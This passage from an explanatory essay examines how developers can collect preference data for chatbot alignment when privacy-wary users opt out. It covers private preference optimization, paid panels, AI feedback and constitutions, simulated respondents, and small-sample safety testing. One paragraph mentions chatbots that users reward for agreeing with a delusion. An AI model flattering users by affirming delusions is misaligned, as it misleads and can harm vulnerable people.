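These were small networks doing much simpler tasks than a chatbot's, and group size wasn't the only factor, since the private model did well on some rare categories of animal. Still, the results suggest that two remedies conflict. Correcting for missing wary users means giving more weight to those who remain, whereas differential privacy limits how much any one person can influence the model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that the usual privacy calculation no longer holds if a developer repeats or overweights some examples. The developer would have to add more noise to compensate,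 which would hurt the same small group.

### Protecting only the preference

In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that the standard method barely worked on preference data. They then protected only the choice between the two answers, not the prompt or the answers themselves.

Each comparison pushes the model's weights along one line, and reversing the person's choice changes only the direction and size of the push. PrivDPO therefore needs to add randomness only along that line. It usually pushes the model towards the chosen answer harder than normal, and otherwise pushes it the other way, so that the average push is correct. The table shows how often a model with 3 billion weights favoured the answer a person had chosen, in comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 data that it had not seen in training. Guessing would score 50%.

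| Training method | What it protects | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Nothing | None | 64.8% |
| Standard differential privacy | The whole record | 16 | 55% |
| Randomly reversed choices | The choice | 1 | 60.3% |
| PrivDPO | The choice | 1 | 63.6% |
| PrivDPO | The choice | 0.5 | 59.4% |

With an ε of 1, PrivDPO kept most of what a model learns from ordinary training. It also worked on a model with 32 billion weights, which reached 65.2% with a stricter ε of 0.5. Jiang's team tested whether an attacker could recover people's choices from the finished model. The attacker gained 7–10 percentage points on comparisons used in training when the model was trained the ordinary way, but less than 1 point when it was trained with PrivDPO at an ε of 0.5.

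PrivDPO suits a paid reviewer who compares two summaries of a public post. It would do little to protect a chatbot user who asks about an HIV test, because the question itself is sensitive. It also protects each comparison separately rather than protecting the person across all of them. If someone makes ten choices that all reveal the same political view, each with an ε of 0.5, the total is 5, and the limit rises from a factor of 1.6 to about 150. The main results are averages over whole datasets, which could hide worse results for a small group.

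Another approach, from *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026), adds the noise only while training the reward model. Later stages of RLHF use the reward model instead of the original comparisons, so they can't reveal more about people's choices than the reward model already does.

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, protect the prompts as well. They group similar preferences, train a small reward model for each group with added noise, and use those models to choose between new answers to public prompts. A developer can then train on the resulting synthetic preferences without reusing the originals. With GPT-4o as the judge, a small model trained on this synthetic data with an ε of 2 won 56% of its comparisons, compared with 37% for one trained on the real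 data. The new answers, which a language model wrote, were probably better than those in the original dataset, since privacy noise can't explain an improvement.

The method discards groups with too few comparisons, because the privacy calculation requires a minimum group size. It also samples the remaining groups in proportion to their share of the original data. If wary people supplied 25% of the comparisons when they should have supplied 40%, the synthetic data would have the same shortage. Public prompts also include few of the subjects people are afraid to raise.

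### Paying a representative panel

A paid panel avoids the problems of permission and rating because it doesn't depend on users' settings or on whether they click to rate responses. Paying PRISM's 1,500 participants cost only about £16,000, excluding platform fees and the researchers' time. In the invented example of trusting and wary users, a random sample of about 123 people was as accurate as the huge but biased dataset. Paying that many people at PRISM's rate would cost around £1,300.

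The hard part is getting a random sample, because people also refuse to take part in panels, some before they see any questions. The Pew Research Center recruits its American panel by posting invitations to random addresses, but it typically reports a response rate of about 3% after counting everyone who declined at any stage.

A low response rate doesn't prove that a panel is biased. In a 2008 review of 59 studies, Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva found that response rates were a poor guide to bias. But someone who distrusts AI companies could plausibly refuse both to share chats and to join a panel that trains chatbots. The panel would then underrepresent the same people as the chat logs.

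Higher pay might not persuade such people. Tran and colleagues asked ChatGPT users how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to give chatbots access to their chat history. Their answers averaged 63 when the reward was more personalized answers and 61 when it was a subscription worth $200 a month. People were far less willing to share their email, averaging 17 and 25 for the same rewards. The offers were hypothetical, but the results suggest that people won't share certain kinds of data in return for a moderate reward.

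Companies can also interview users. Anthropic invites Claude users to research interviews and may combine their answers with summaries of how people use Claude. An interview can reveal why someone disliked a response, which a click can't. But interviews rely on volunteers, and a user who is wary of leaving a chat log has no obvious reason to give Anthropic an interview.

Recruiting wary people isn't enough if the majority's preferences then outweigh theirs in training. To prevent this, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) proposes training separate reward models for different kinds of preference.

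A developer could also train the model to serve the worst-off group as well as possible instead of maximizing the average. In the invented example, 40% of trusting users and 70% of wary ones prefer answer A. Under this rule, the model would give A half the time, and both groups would get the answer they prefer in 50% of cases. Group size doesn't affect this result, so it would be the same if half the wary users left. But the developer has to know who is wary and what they prefer. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that as a minority's share of the data shrank, even a method based on this rule served it worse, because the estimate of its preferences became less accurate. The paper proposes learning what the groups have in common from everyone's data, which leaves less to learn from the minority alone.

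### AI judges and written principles

AI feedback requires none of the user's four decisions. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model answered harmful requests, then criticized and rewrote its answers using a short list of principles, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and those comparisons replaced human judgments of harmlessness. Bai's team still used human comparisons for helpfulness.

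Comparisons made by AI can be about as useful for training as those made by people. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Harrison Lee, Samrat Phatale and colleagues at Google trained models to summarize posts using one kind or the other. People preferred the AI-trained model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the human-trained model's 73% of the time. When people compared the two trained models with each other, they chose each equally often. On a test of harmlessness, 88% of the AI-trained model's answers were rated harmless, compared with 76% of the human-trained model's. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

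By 2026 AI judgments had become routine. In January Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, and Claude uses it to produce training conversations and rank possible answers. But Anthropic and OpenAI still pay human reviewers. The large developers don't appear to publish what share of their comparisons comes from AI.

Written principles have a clear advantage over ratings because a developer can use them to tell a chatbot not to agree with a delusion, even though users may reward it for agreeing. The principle also protects people who never rated anything, including those who avoid the product.

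An AI judge still has to interpret the principle, and it learned how to do so from human text and earlier human feedback. Suppose it must choose the more respectful of two replies to someone who has relapsed into drinking. If its training data came mostly from people who like direct answers, it may treat bluntness as respectful to an adult, while many people in that situation would feel scolded. It will then apply that interpretation to a million comparisons, whereas human reviewers would disagree with one another, which would at least show the developer that the question is open.

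### Simulating the people who are missing

A developer could also prompt a model to answer as someone else, such as a 70-year-old widow who distrusts technology companies. Simulated people never refuse to take part, so this would be an ideal remedy if the model's answers matched what such people want.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT play the respondents to a major American election survey and answer its questions. The average answers were close to the real ones, but ChatGPT's answers varied less than real people's and often misrepresented how people's traits related to their opinions. The results also changed when the researchers made small changes to the prompt or repeated the exercise a few months later.

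Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four models with 3,200 people in a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. When the models answered as members of a demographic group, their answers were often closer to what outsiders imagined the group would say than to what its members said. The models also made the group look more uniform than it was. One likely reason is that outsiders wrote much of the text about a group in a model's training data.

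Flattening matters for training because it can change which answer wins. In the invented example, 60% of the public is trusting and 40% is wary. Answer A is preferred by 40% of trusting people and 70% of wary people, so its true support is 52%. Suppose every simulated person gives the most common answer in their group. All the trusting people then choose B and all the wary people choose A, which puts support for A at 40%. This is further from the true figure than the 47.5% from the data with too few wary people, even though the simulation includes the right number of them.

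Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues found a similar limit when they studied whose opinions models reflect. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers somewhat closer to that group's, but the groups it had represented poorly before remained so.

Simulations improve when they start from detailed information about real people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had a model answer a general social survey as each of them. The model's answers matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. Simulations based only on demographic traits reached about 71%. But people had to speak openly to an interviewer for two hours, so this method requires at least as much trust as using a chatbot. Researchers don't appear to have tested how well models imitate people who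 refuse to take part in such studies, and it is hard to see how they could without getting some of those people to answer.

### How much human evidence the substitutes still need

The argument that public trust matters less than it used to is fairly strong for most of the training data. A developer that can use AI to produce millions of adequate comparisons from a few dozen pages of principles doesn't need millions of users to provide them. Where a program can check the answer, the developer may not need human judgments at all. If half of all users opted out, AI feedback could probably replace most of the lost volume within weeks.

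AI feedback still requires someone to choose the principles and check whether the trained model is any good. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Only about half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. A model trained on the public's principles was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias. Anthropic's staff could not have known which principles they had left out without asking. The exercise used no chat logs, so it depended far less on trust than training on conversations does, though it presumably missed people who refuse surveys.

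Testing is harder to separate from real use. OpenAI builds some of its main safety tests from difficult conversations in its logs, and a model asked to invent such conversations may leave out what makes real ones difficult. A person in distress may contradict themselves, change the subject for twenty messages and mention the important fact in passing, and a developer that has never seen this won't know to ask the model to include it.

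A test needs far fewer conversations than training does. If a developer checks n randomly chosen conversations and finds no failures, it can be about 95% confident that

true failure rate < 3 / n

If reviewers check 300 conversations about addiction and find no failures, the model's failure rate on that topic is probably below 1%. Almost any chatbot company could collect 300. But this estimate holds only if every conversation about addiction was equally likely to be chosen, including those of people who opted out, used a sealed mode or said they were asking for a friend. If the model fails only in those conversations, checking 300,000 others would not reveal the failures.
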